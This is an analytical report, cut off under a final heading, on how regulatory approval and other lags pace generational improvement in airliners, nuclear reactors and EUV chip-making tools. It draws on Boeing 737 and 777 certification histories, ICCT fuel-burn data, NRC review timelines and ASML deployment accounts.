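| Model | Launch | Certification | Launch to certification | Service entry | Interval since previous generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
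| 737-100 | 1965 | 1967 | 3 years | 1968 | – |
| 737-300 | 1981 | 1984 | 4 years | 1984 | 17 years |
| 737-700 | 1993 | 1997 | 4 years | 1998 | 13 years |
| 737 MAX 8 | 2011 | 2017 | 5½ years | 2017 | 19 years |

The intervals between generations average about 16 years. For the three later generations, the time from launch to certification was between a fifth and a third of the interval. The certification lag is slightly shorter because it starts when the company applies, which is after launch. For the MAX 8, Boeing applied in January 2012 and the FAA finished in March 2017, just over five years later. Boeing was still designing and building the aircraft for much of that time, so instant approval would not have saved all of it.

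Most of the time between generations of the Boeing 737 passed after one generation was certified and before Boeing launched the next. This gap lasted 13 years before the second generation, nine before the third and 14 before the fourth. During those years Boeing sold the current model and developed other airliners, such as the 757 and the 777. If certification had been the main limit, Boeing would have launched each generation as soon as the FAA approved the previous one.

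### Why the latest approvals took longer

The MAX 7 is a shorter version of the MAX 8, and the MAX 10 is a longer one. Deliveries of the MAX 7 were due to begin in 2019, and the MAX 10 was due to enter service in 2023, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* (2026). The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after what it calls "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October, and Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

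The 777-9, a larger jet for long routes, is still waiting for certification. Boeing once aimed to put it into service as early as 2020. By July 2026 the test aircraft had flown more than 4,800 hours, but Boeing had completed only half of the planned certification tests, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said some tests could slip into 2027, according to aero.de's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). The headline of ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* gives the second quarter of 2027. In late November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

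Regulatory review accounts for only part of these delays. It sets the pace of the final tests, because the FAA authorises official flight testing in blocks and Boeing cannot begin a block without permission. The FAA authorised the second-to-last block for the 777-9 in early June 2026. Boeing's staff were also stretched. The same flight-test team was finishing the MAX 7 and MAX 10 while flying four 777-9s, and Ortberg expected to move people to the 777-9 once the smaller jets were done.

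Design faults added more time. Boeing found during flight tests that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions, which could weaken the structure around the engine inlet. Aviation Week describes the redesign as the task that originally determined the schedule for the last two MAX models. Any responsible maker would have fixed this fault, but MAX jets already in service kept flying with the old system, and Boeing will refit them later. The FAA required the redesign before it would approve the MAX 7, so certification kept the new model out of service over a fault that airlines could manage temporarily.

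The 777-9 also has an engine problem. In January 2026, a seal in its GE9X engine, made by GE Aerospace, proved less durable than intended. In September, GE's finance chief was confident that the problem would not delay the plane's entry into service in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*.

The rules also changed during the reviews. After two MAX 8s crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires more thorough safety assessments and more study of how pilots respond to warnings. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the MAX 10 is the first airliner to meet the act in full. It has an improved system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air, because false readings of this angle contributed to both crashes. Much of the extra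 work was paperwork. In July 2026 Boeing had finished 98 percent of the MAX 10's certification flight tests but only 60 percent of the last of several reviews of its development process.

Some of this delay should not recur. Boeing (2026) lists the pandemic and the move to new certification processes among the difficulties the MAX 7 team faced. The company says it now understands the requirements better and expects to develop future aircraft faster. Boeing has an interest in saying so, and the claim cannot be tested until it develops its next new aircraft.

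The FAA has also restricted Boeing's production of approved designs, which is separate from its review of new ones. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX jets in 2019, after the crashes, and for 787s in 2022, because of poor production quality. It also limited MAX output after a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, and allowed an increase in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*).

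The causes overlapped, so nobody can simply divide the years of delay among them. The delays to the MAX 7 and MAX 10 matter less for long-run improvement than their length suggests, because both use the same generation of engines and wings as the MAX 8, which airlines could buy in the meantime.

### Fuel efficiency since 1970

The best long record of improvement comes from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that favours stricter environmental standards. In *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, Hameed and Rutherford (2025) used delivery records for about 46,000 jets from 1960 to 2024. They matched most aircraft-engine pairs to a model in Piano, a program that simulates aircraft performance. They then simulated each pair with standard seating at nine combinations of load and distance, and used the total fuel burned from departure gate to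 arrival gate to calculate the fuel needed to carry one tonne one kilometre. For each year they averaged this figure over all new aircraft, giving more weight to types that airlines bought in larger numbers and that burned more fuel.

Between 1970 and 2024, the fuel burn of the average new jet fell by 43 percent. Hameed and Rutherford start from 1970 because their coverage of earlier passenger jets is poor. They also assume that an aircraft type burns the same amount of fuel throughout its production, although a package of engine improvements can save 2 or 3 percent. Their figures therefore mainly reflect the arrival of new models and changes in what airlines buy.

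Fuel burn fell by 3.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019, when the MAX and its European rival, the Airbus A320neo, entered service, but rose slightly from 2020 to 2024. Makers had introduced 32 new types in the late 1990s and 17 between 2015 and 2019, but only four in the next five years. Those four made up 1 percent of deliveries. The ICCT's press release, *Aircraft efficiency improvements have stalled, stronger standards needed*, attributes the plateau mainly to the fall in new type certifications. The counts of new types include new versions of existing aircraft, such as the long-range Airbus A321XLR, not just completely new designs.

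### Why efficiency takes 67 years to double

A new jet in 2024 burned 43 percent less fuel for the same work than one in 1970, so it did about 1.75 times as much work per tonne of fuel (1/0.57). Over 54 years, that is growth of about 1 percent a year (ln 1.75 / 54). At that rate, efficiency doubles in about 67 years.

Hameed and Rutherford report that each generation of aircraft has typically burned about 15 percent less fuel than the one it replaced. Efficiency therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.85, or 1.176, per generation and doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.176, or about 4.3, generations. Dividing the 67-year doubling time by 4.3 gives about 16 years between generations. This matches the average interval for the 737, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the study covers every maker and a changing mix of large and small jets.

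Airliners have improved at about one-nineteenth of the 20 percent a year that the guide 1/*L* gives for a five-year lag. The small gain per generation, 17.6 percent, accounts for a factor of about six, since ln 1.176 is about 0.16, and the roughly 11 years in each cycle beyond the lag account for a factor of about three.

The next table changes one thing at a time. Its first row uses the historical averages and counts five of the 16 years as certification.

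| Case | Interval between generations | Efficiency doubles in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical average | 16 years | 67 years |
| Certification takes ten years instead of five | 21 years | 88 years |
| Certification is instant | 11 years | 45 years |
| Each generation saves 30 percent of fuel instead of 15 | 16 years | 30 years |
| Only the five-year certification remains | 5 years | 21 years |

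Doubling the fuel saving per generation would help more than abolishing certification. The 45-year figure for instant certification is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that makers would bring forward each new launch by the full five years. Boeing's long pauses between the approval of one 737 and the launch of the next suggest that they would not. Certification would matter most in the last row's scenario, where AI makes design and production almost instant and companies launch a new generation at every opportunity, because the five-year lag would then be the whole cycle.

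The size of a gain also depends on what is measured. Boeing states that the MAX 7 uses 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it typically replaces, and that its noise affects an area 50 percent smaller. If noise performance is measured by that area, it doubled in one replacement.

Copying aircraft has been much faster than improving them. Makers delivered about 1,300 jets in the early 1970s and 8,200 between 2015 and 2019. Deliveries doubled about every 17 years, compared with a doubling time of 67 years for fuel efficiency. Demand for air travel set much of the pace of deliveries, so the rules on copying would allow a doubling time shorter than 17 years.

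### Does certification discourage new types?

The re-approval rules give manufacturers a reason to modify old designs, and a company that expects a long and costly review may never start a new type of aircraft. A record of approvals would not include the aircraft that companies decided not to develop.

The shift towards derivatives fits this explanation. Makers have recently put new engines on existing designs, as with the MAX, the A320neo and the A330neo, rather than designing new aircraft like the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350. New engines save fuel, but Hameed and Rutherford note that keeping an old fuselage gives up much of the possible improvement in aerodynamics and structure. They cite earlier research showing that makers could cut fuel burn by up to 2.2 percent a year if they adopted every cost-effective technology. At that rate, efficiency would double in 31 years. If the burden of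 certification explained the whole difference between 1 and 2.2 percent, it would account for more than half of the present doubling time.

International carbon dioxide standards are stricter for new aircraft types than for existing ones, which can favour derivatives such as the A321XLR. The A321XLR beats the standard for existing types by only 3 percent and would fail the stricter one, which it didn't have to meet because it is a version of an already approved aircraft. Hameed and Rutherford warn that a new-type standard set too high could lead a maker to abandon a new aircraft and keep selling an older, dirtier one. Strict safety rules for new types could have the same effect.

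However, makers have other reasons to prefer derivatives. A new type needs new tooling and usually more pilot training, and airlines like aircraft that share parts with the ones they own. Boeing also has little commercial pressure to replace the MAX. By the end of June 2026, it had delivered about 2,300 of the more than 7,200 ordered and had almost 5,000 left to build. Hameed and Rutherford report that Boeing plans no new types beyond the 777X until the mid-2030s, and that Airbus does not plan to certify a successor to the A320neo until after 2035.

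The timing of the decline in new types is not clear evidence that certification caused it, either. The number of new types per five-year period fell by almost half between the late 1990s and 2015–2019, mostly before the MAX crashes and entirely before the 2020 act. The number of active makers was also falling, from 11 in the late 1990s to seven by 2024. And if makers chose derivatives mainly to save time in review, the MAX 7 did not serve that purpose well, since its amended certificate took about as long as certification of the slowest new types.

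Hameed and Rutherford do not measure the cost of certification, so their data cannot separate it from the other costs of a new aircraft. They propose tougher fuel standards, carbon prices and higher landing fees for inefficient aircraft, among other remedies. All of these would make airlines or makers want better designs sooner, which is consistent with weak incentives being the larger cause. Certification probably adds to the preference for derivatives, but a comparison with military and lightly regulated aircraft would better test how much.

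### What one airliner supplies to the next

Airliners rarely help to build other airliners. One exception is the converted 747s that Boeing uses to move large sections of the 787, but that job needs a big aircraft, not a new one. Engines, experience and the type certificate link one generation of airliners to the next.

Much of the improvement in aircraft comes from their engines, which makers can develop without the latest airliner. GE flight-tested the GE9X on a converted 747, a model that entered service in 1970. An engine maker can also start work on a better engine before the current one enters passenger service.

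Twin-engine airliners once had to build up experience in service before they could fly far from an airport. They need special approval, known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations), for routes more than 60 minutes from an airport where they could land in an emergency. In 1985 the FAA began to allow flights up to 120 minutes away for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable in airline service. An airline then needed a year of experience at that limit before it could go to 180 minutes. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with approval for 180 minutes because Boeing and its engine supplier had done extra tests in place of the usual years of service.

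Those tests can now be short. In late 2003 Boeing flew two 777-300ERs, a longer-range version of the 777, on 38 flights totalling 267 hours over several weeks. On eight flights the crew shut down an engine for long periods, once for almost six and a half hours. Aviation Week expects the 777-9's tests to follow this model. A few weeks of flying, after extensive ground testing, can therefore replace a wait that might otherwise recur with every new twin-engine type.

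Tests can't replace all experience. The two MAX crashes exposed a danger that about five years of certification had missed, and the lessons changed the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Under the FAA's plan, MAX jets already in service must also have the new protections against false angle-of-attack readings by October 2029. Refits can bring an improvement to older aircraft, so airlines don't always have to wait for the next generation.

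Buyers can make the wait longer than the regulator requires. Lufthansa hoped to start flying the 777-9 on routes that need no ETOPS approval, but Ortberg said Boeing would not deliver any until the ETOPS tests were complete, because customers want aircraft that can fly the long routes.

The third link is the existing type certificate. The FAA based its amended certificate for the MAX on the one for the previous generation of 737, which shortened the review. This link does require an earlier approved aircraft, but that aircraft can be decades old, and a maker that already has one can start designing without waiting for another to be approved.

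A late certificate also delays income that could fund the next project, because airlines pay much of the price on delivery. Boeing reduced the wait for its customers by building 777-9s before approval, and now has to modify them. Emirates plans to refuse the first ten built for it, according to Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s*. As with the F-35, the cost of starting production early depends on how much the design changes afterwards.

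### An electric air taxi

A new company has no type certificate to amend. Joby Aviation of California is developing an electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries a pilot and four passengers up to 150 miles. Its chief executive, JoeBen Bevirt, told a congressional committee that Joby applied in 2018 for type certification, which has five stages.

The first stage of certification sets the safety rules that the aircraft must meet. The FAA signed an initial version of these rules in 2019 and a more advanced one in 2020, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Becomes First eVTOL Company to Submit Area-Specific Certification Plan*. The second stage settles how the company will show that the aircraft meets those rules. Joby had completed it by February 2023, according to the company's *Joby Completes Second Stage of Certification Process* (2023). The company's *Joby Completes Third Stage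 of FAA Certification Process* (2024) reports that Joby had finished the third stage, its detailed certification plans, by February 2024.

Testing has taken longer than Joby hoped. In November 2025 the company switched on the first aircraft built for the official flight tests and expected flight testing to begin in 2026, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (2025). Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reports that in July 2026 Joby was aiming for commercial flights by the end of the year but still had work to finish before test flights could count towards certification. By 12 November, Joby and its rival Archer had both postponed their first passenger operations to 2027, according to Ryan's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026).

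Joby has waited about eight years, near the top of the FAA's range for a new type. It spent more than five of those years agreeing with the FAA on what to prove and how to prove it. Much of that should be a one-time delay, because the FAA was also working out how to certify a new kind of aircraft. Bevirt said the agency had spent the past decade creating a path for electric aircraft. If Joby's next model could reuse those agreements and repeat only the last two stages, the wait might be closer to three or four years. That would still be long for a company that wanted to improve its aircraft every year, but Joby flew prototypes throughout the process and can use what it learned to design the next model.

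## The record of reactors

American reactor developers have lost at least as much time to construction and to the search for customers as to approval, and those who returned to the NRC with an improved design got a much faster second review. In principle, approval should slow reactors more than aircraft, because even a test reactor needs permission to run, which leaves its developer less room to learn while waiting.

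### Seven designs and their dates

The table shows how seven reactor designs moved through American licensing. A company needs further permission to build a plant after its design is approved, and to run the plant after it receives a construction permit.

| Design | Application accepted | Safety review finished | Approval | Construction start | First operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
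| Westinghouse AP600 | December 1992 | September 1998 | December 1999 (design) | Never built | – |
| Westinghouse AP1000 | June 2002 | September 2004 | January 2006 (design) | 2009 in China, 2013 in the US | 2018 in China, 2023 in the US |
| NuScale US600 | March 2017 | August 2020 | January 2023 (design) | – | – |
| NuScale US460 | July 2023 | May 2025 | May 2025 (design) | – | – |
| Kairos Hermes | November 2021 | June 2023 | December 2023 (construction) | May 2025 | Builders due to finish in 2028 |
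| Kairos Hermes 2 | September 2023 | July 2024 | November 2024 (construction) | April 2026 | – |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | May 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 (construction) | April 2026 | Planned for 2031 |

Three of the four approved designs from Westinghouse and NuScale have produced no electricity. No one bought the AP600. The utilities behind NuScale's first planned plant cancelled it in 2023. When the NRC approved the US460, NuScale's commercial partner was still talking with potential customers, according to POWER Magazine.

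The AP1000 took about 21 years from its first application to commercial operation in the US. Ten of those years passed between the first nuclear concrete and commercial operation at the first of two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. China did its own licensing of the AP1000 and started building in 2009, four years before the US, but its first unit took nine years.

### Faster second reviews

The next table measures each safety review from the day the NRC accepted the application to its final safety report.

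| Family | First review | Second review | Change in heat output per reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP600 to AP1000 | 68 months | 27 months | 76 percent more |
| NuScale US600 to US460 | 41 months | 22 months | 56 percent more |
| Hermes to Hermes 2 | 18 months | 10 months | None |

The AP1000 review took between 40 and 56 percent as long as the AP600 review. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Steve Tritch, then Westinghouse's chief executive, credited the short review to the design being "basically a power uprate" of the AP600.

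Westinghouse could reuse much of its AP600 test evidence for the larger AP1000. Both designs cool the core after an accident by gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas instead of pumps. To get the AP600 certified, the company had to show that this worked, using full-size piping at an Italian laboratory and scale models of the whole cooling system. The NRC's *Applicability of AP600 Standard Plant Design Analysis Codes, Test Program and Exemptions* (2002) accepted most of these results, and the computer programs checked against them, for the AP1000.

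The exceptions arose mainly where higher power took the reactor outside the tested range. In some accidents, the AP1000 opens large valves to lower its pressure, and the escaping steam can carry away water that should cover the core. The NRC staff found too little data to predict how much water the AP1000 would lose. One formula also overestimated heat transfer at high power, an error that mattered more in the AP1000.

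The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, were more critical. Westinghouse and the NRC staff had treated a test as relevant if certain physical ratios in the test rig were between half and twice those in the real reactor. In *Phase 2 Pre-Application Review for AP1000 Passive Plant Design* (2002), the committee agreed that the tests could be reused but said it had seen no technical justification for that range. It also said that adding a second error to a computer program to offset the first was bad practice.

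The 27 months also leave out preparation. In May 2000, nearly two years before it applied, Westinghouse asked the NRC to begin assessing what it could reuse. The safety review ended four years and four months after that request.

Reviews did not keep getting shorter either. According to the NRC's *Issued Design Certification*, Westinghouse applied to amend the AP1000 certification in May 2007, revised the application three times and received approval in December 2011. The amendment took four years and seven months, longer than the original certification. The revisions may have caused most of the delay, but improving a design during a review still delays its approval.

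For the US460, the NRC and its advisers reviewed only what NuScale had changed since the US600. This cut meetings by 70 percent and formal letters from 28 to one, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). NuScale had also dealt with earlier objections, for example by testing its emergency cooling valves and adding boron to stop the chain reaction from restarting after an accident.

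Acceptance took longer the second time, however. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* dates the application to January 2017 and its acceptance to March. The NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents* shows a seven-month gap between submission in January 2023 and acceptance in July. Counted from submission, the two safety reviews took 44 and 29 months, so the second was a third shorter rather than nearly half. NuScale also chose a simpler approval for the US460, which avoided the kind of rulemaking that took two and a half years after the US600 safety report.

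Kairos Power, a California company, had the easiest second review because it changed the least. Hermes is a test reactor that produces 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity, and the Hermes 2 application was for two reactors of the same size with a shared steam turbine. The NRC (2024) finished the review nearly four months early and used about 60 percent fewer resources than it had expected. The site was next to the first one, so the agency could also write a shorter assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement (*NRC signs off on environmental review for Hermes 2 test reactors*, Nuclear News, 2024).

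Ten months is therefore closer to the time needed to approve a copy than to the time needed to approve an improvement. Kairos has since enlarged its plans. World Nuclear News' *Regulator extends Hermes 1 reactor construction deadline* gives the output of Hermes 2 as up to 50 megawatts of electricity. Two reactors that each produce 35 megawatts of heat couldn't supply that much, so the original review didn't cover the plant Kairos now intends to build.

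### Why new fuel takes years

A new generation of reactors may need five steps: fuel qualification, design review, a site licence, construction and enough operation to learn from. Fuel qualification can take the longest, but only a new kind of fuel needs it.

Reactor fuel must hold in its radioactive products through years of heat and neutron bombardment. The damage builds up as uranium atoms split, so a test has to run until the same share of atoms has split as would in service. A test reactor with more neutrons can shorten the wait, but faster splitting also makes the fuel hotter. Beyond some point, the test would expose the fuel to conditions it will never meet in service.

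The US Department of Energy's Advanced Gas Reactor programme tested TRISO fuel, uranium grains less than a millimetre across coated in carbon and silicon carbide. Its first experiment began at Idaho National Laboratory in December 2006 with about 300,000 particles. By November 2009, about a fifth of the uranium atoms in the most exposed fuel had split, and no particle had failed. The fuel received the equivalent of 620 days at full power, but this took nearly three years because the test reactor stopped regularly for refuelling and maintenance.

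Researchers then heated samples in furnaces to 1,600 degrees Celsius and above, to see whether they would survive an accident. A second irradiation ran from 2010 to 2013. In August 2020, almost 14 years after the first experiment began, the NRC accepted a report on the fuel's performance that relied on both irradiations.

Uninterrupted irradiation would have saved about 14 months on the first experiment, and running the two experiments at the same time could have saved three years or more. Neither change would have removed the 620 days. If every generation needed a new fuel with a test of that length, and designers could not choose the fuel until they had the results, each generation would take at least 20 months, even with instant review and construction.

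Most generations can avoid this wait. Hermes and the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy, both use TRISO fuel, so their developers can build on the same evidence. They do not need to repeat the fuel programme unless a later design runs hotter or splits more of its uranium than the tests covered. Existing fuel data therefore also limit how much each generation can improve without another delay.

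### Kairos's cycle without a review

Kairos plans to learn by building a series of machines, each closer to a commercial plant than the last. It began with full-size test units that contained no nuclear fuel, so they needed no reactor licence. Hermes comes next and will provide operating data. Hermes 2 is also meant to generate electricity, and Kairos is aiming for commercial plants in the early 2030s. In 2023 the company described the commercial version as a 140-megawatt reactor and expected Hermes to start in 2026, according to ANS's *Kairos applies for permit to build two-unit Hermes plant*.

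The NRC received the first part of the Hermes application in September 2021 and issued the permit in December 2023. The cycle will take a little over eight years if builders finish in mid-2028, the operating licence is ready by then, and engineers need 18 months of operation before they can apply what they have learned.

| Case | Application to usable lessons |
| --- | --- |
| Current schedule | 8.3 years |
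| Permit granted at once | 6.0 years |
| Normal review, but construction finished by the end of 2026 | 6.8 years |
| Normal review, and everything else done in one year | 3.2 years |

Instant review would shorten the cycle by at most 27 percent. If each generation doubled performance, the doubling time would fall from 8.3 years to six. The slip in construction from 2026 to 2028 added about a year and a half, two thirds as long as the whole review. The last row represents very fast AI design and construction, where the same review would take up more than two thirds of the cycle.

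Even six years is probably too optimistic an estimate with an instant permit. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Kairos told the NRC it had delayed construction to rehearse new building techniques on non-nuclear structures, and that clearing old buildings from the site took more work than planned. Work on the safety-related foundations began 16 months after the permit, and Kairos would still have had to clear the site and practice the new techniques if the permit had come earlier.

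Approval did not hold up Hermes 2 either. Kairos applied for it in July 2023, five months before the NRC issued the Hermes permit, so the two generations overlapped. The NRC issued the Hermes 2 permits in November 2024, and Kairos broke ground 17 months later. Kairos could do this without any results from Hermes because Hermes 2 initially differed so little from Hermes. The commercial reactor depends more on operating data, so a late start to Hermes may delay it.

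### A Chinese test reactor and its successor

China has completed the kind of cycle that Kairos is attempting. The HTR-10, a small reactor at Tsinghua University near Beijing that uses TRISO particles in graphite balls, started its first chain reaction in December 2000 and reached full power in 2003. Researchers then switched off its cooling flow without inserting the control rods, and the reactor shut itself down. Its successor, the HTR-PM, has two reactors that feed one turbine. Builders poured the first concrete in December 2012, the first reactor started in September 2021, and commercial operation began in December 2023.

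Heat output per reactor rose from 10 to 250 megawatts in the nearly 21 years between the two start-ups, or a doubling about every four and a half years. This rate overstates the technical progress, because Germany had already run a much larger reactor of the same kind in the 1980s.

Building the HTR-PM took nine of the 21 years. Builders were about to pour the first concrete when China halted approvals after the March 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, which involved a completely different kind of reactor. The resulting delay accounts for more than a year and a half of the other 12 years.

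### Faster American reviews since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to adopt binding deadlines, including 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The NRC may pause that period only if the applicant fails to do its part. The order also calls for a cap on the NRC's hourly review fees, so that the agency does not earn more from a slow review.

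Two recent construction permits came within 18 months of the final submission or the NRC's acceptance of the application. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, submitted the last part of its application for a small reactor at Clinch River on 20 May 2025, according to the NRC. *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) reported the approval on 29 September 2026. The chemical company Dow and X-energy applied to build the Xe-100 at Long Mott in Texas. The NRC accepted their application on 12 May 2025 and issued the permit on 9 November 2026, three days short of 18 months later (Patel, 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*), although the companies had filed before the acceptance date.

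The Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, took longer, but the NRC had accepted its application a year before the order. The agency originally planned a 27-month safety review and finished it about eight months early, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*. It issued the permit in March 2026, 22 months after accepting the application.

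The order isn't the only reason these reviews were short. The NRC issued the Hermes 2 permits six months before the order, 14 months after accepting the application. Developers also spent years talking with the agency before applying, and the 18 months don't include that time.

All three permits of 2026 also cover only construction. Before each plant can run, its owner will have to show that the finished design is safe and get an operating licence. If each decision takes 18 months, the two add up to three years, but the second review can take place during construction. At Kemmerer, the builders have until 2031. TerraPower kept that date after its lead contractor left in September 2026, according to Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*.

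Nobody yet knows how fast reviews will be under Part 53, the new voluntary licensing route. TerraPower expects its operating licence application for Kemmerer to be the first to use it. The NRC agreed to waive the review fees in its *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026), dated 2 December, partly because it expects to learn from the review while it writes guidance for later applicants. The first review may therefore be slower than those that follow, as it was in the three families above.

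### Four reactors at almost no power

A second order of May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to authorise at least three test reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, with the aim of bringing each to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

Four reactors met the date. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the Mark-0 from Antares Nuclear, the Ward 250 from Valar Atomics and Unity from Deployable Energy did so in June, and Aalo-X from Aalo Atomics did so early on 4 July. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months. Hermes, a larger and more complete machine, will need about four years from groundbreaking to the end of construction.

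At least three of the four reactors ran at zero power, meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. The Department of Energy describes the Mark-0's first test this way, as well as the runs of Ward 250 and Aalo-X. Its announcement of Unity's success did not include a power level.

A zero-power test lets engineers measure how much fuel the core needs and how strongly the control rods affect it, and compare the results with their calculations. They also gain practice in handling fuel, building a reactor and getting it authorised. But the test barely wears the fuel, and it cannot show whether the cooling system can remove the heat produced at full power or how fast hot coolant corrodes the pipes.

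The four reactors therefore count as prototypes, but not as a usable generation. They produced no energy for customers and little of the operating experience that a successor needs. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) wrote in the headline of *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*, "Now comes the hard part." Even so, going from a presidential order to four working cores in 13 months is fast. If engineers can test a new core every year, core physics need not limit the pace of improvement.

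### Safety and independence

Critics doubt that the reviews can be this fast and still be thorough. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused the NRC of rushing the Kemmerer safety review to meet the administration's schedule. He objected in particular that the plant will not have a conventional containment building and that the staff put off important questions until the operating licence review. NRC procedure allows such deferrals, since a construction permit does not require a finished design and the agency can still refuse the operating licence. But by then the owner will have spent billions of dollars, and the agency will find it much harder to demand a major change.

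The pilot programme drew a different complaint. NPR reported in January 2026 that the Department of Energy had cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security rules for the new reactors, and had shown the new versions to the companies but not to the public. The department replied that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation without making the reactors less safe. Four zero-power tests cannot show whether that is true, because a core that has barely run contains very little of the radioactive material that makes a reactor accident dangerous. But the NRC now allows companies to cite the programme's authorisations in commercial applications, so any weakness in them could carry over to larger plants.

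Other critics worry about the NRC's independence. The May 2025 order requires the agency to rewrite its rules with White House officials, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who called the removal illegal. The White House responded that the president may remove officials who exercise executive power. Supporters of the reforms add that a long review is not necessarily a careful one, and that delays to nuclear power also cause harm, such as more pollution from coal. The second reviews support part of this argument, since the NRC saved time by not reopening settled questions.

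A loss of trust could also lengthen the cycle. Foreign regulators that no longer relied on the NRC's judgement would repeat more of its work, and a serious accident could stop approvals, as Fukushima did in China. Saving a year on each review would not be worthwhile if it led to a halt of several years.

### Where a new reactor enters the loop

Building a new reactor does not require electricity from its predecessor. The steelworks and factories that supply its parts can run on electricity from gas, solar panels or old reactors. A utility can also keep building an approved design while regulators review a better one.

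Suppose an improved reactor would give 20 percent more capacity for the same money but has to wait five years for approval. During those years, a utility can still add capacity by spending the same amount on the old model, but it adds one sixth less than it could have with the new one.

Site licences delay copies of a reactor as well as new designs, and the wait of 16 to 18 months for each site is significant. But a site's owner can apply before a reactor at another site is finished. If utilities apply for many sites in advance, and the NRC has enough staff to review the applications at the same time, the wait delays the whole series only once.

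A new reactor contributes to the next design mainly through the data it produces. In NuScale's steam generators, for example, boiling water can surge back and forth in the long coiled tubes and slowly wear them out. This worried the NRC's advisers during the US600 review, and NuScale did not eliminate the surges in the US460. It will instead limit the time a reactor spends in conditions that cause them, and inspect the tubes. The advisers expect the first reactor's start-up and early operation to show how well this works. NuScale had taken two designs through review without a reactor that could supply this evidence. Approval took years in both cases, but if the US600 had found a customer, a reactor might have been running before the third design.

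In some designs, fuel links one reactor more closely to the next. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and the surplus can start another reactor. If a country had no other source of that fuel, a delay to each breeder would also delay the ones after it, slowing even the construction of copies of an existing design. Most planned reactors use enriched uranium instead. The more advanced ones need uranium that is more highly enriched than usual, which few plants produce. A new enrichment plant, rather than a new reactor, would relieve that shortage.

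Supply chains also depend on orders. A factory that makes reactor vessels gets better and cheaper with practice, which it can get by building copies of an approved design. It loses that practice if customers wait for regulators to approve a better one. This is the main way a slow review of an improved reactor could also slow construction of the old one, though a utility that needs power soon has little reason to wait.

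## The record of chip-making tools

No authority licenses the machines that print the most advanced chips, but chipmakers still take years to start using a new type in production. ASML's first pre-production extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine dates from 2010, and the first phone containing chips made with EUV dates from 2019, according to *Making EUV*, the company's own account (Hofman, 2022).

These scanners project each pattern from a plate called a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the light used in the best older scanners. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

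### From delivery to finished chips

ASML tests each scanner at its own factory before shipping it in pieces. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the EXE:5200B, which Intel tested in 2025, fills 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble at the customer's site. The customer's acceptance test then takes place under conditions like those of a working factory, according to Bits&Chips.

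The two companies can rearrange these tests to deliver the machine sooner. In 2022, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML sees fast shipments of chip equipment hit results*, ASML skipped some tests at its own factory and left the final ones for the customer's site. This gave chipmakers extra output earlier but delayed ASML's recording of the sale.

An accepted scanner meets its specification but can't make a product yet. The chipmaker still has to adapt the masks, the light-sensitive coating and the chip-design software, and a change to one often forces changes to the others. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, told Hofman that chipmakers needed one or two generations of chip technology to learn how to use EUV fully.

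Finally, the chipmaker qualifies the chips. Engineers send wafers through the whole factory, count the chips that work, and run samples at high temperature and voltage to see how they age. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. If a fault appears only in the final electrical test, each attempt to fix it can take another six months.

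### Why chipmakers avoid changes

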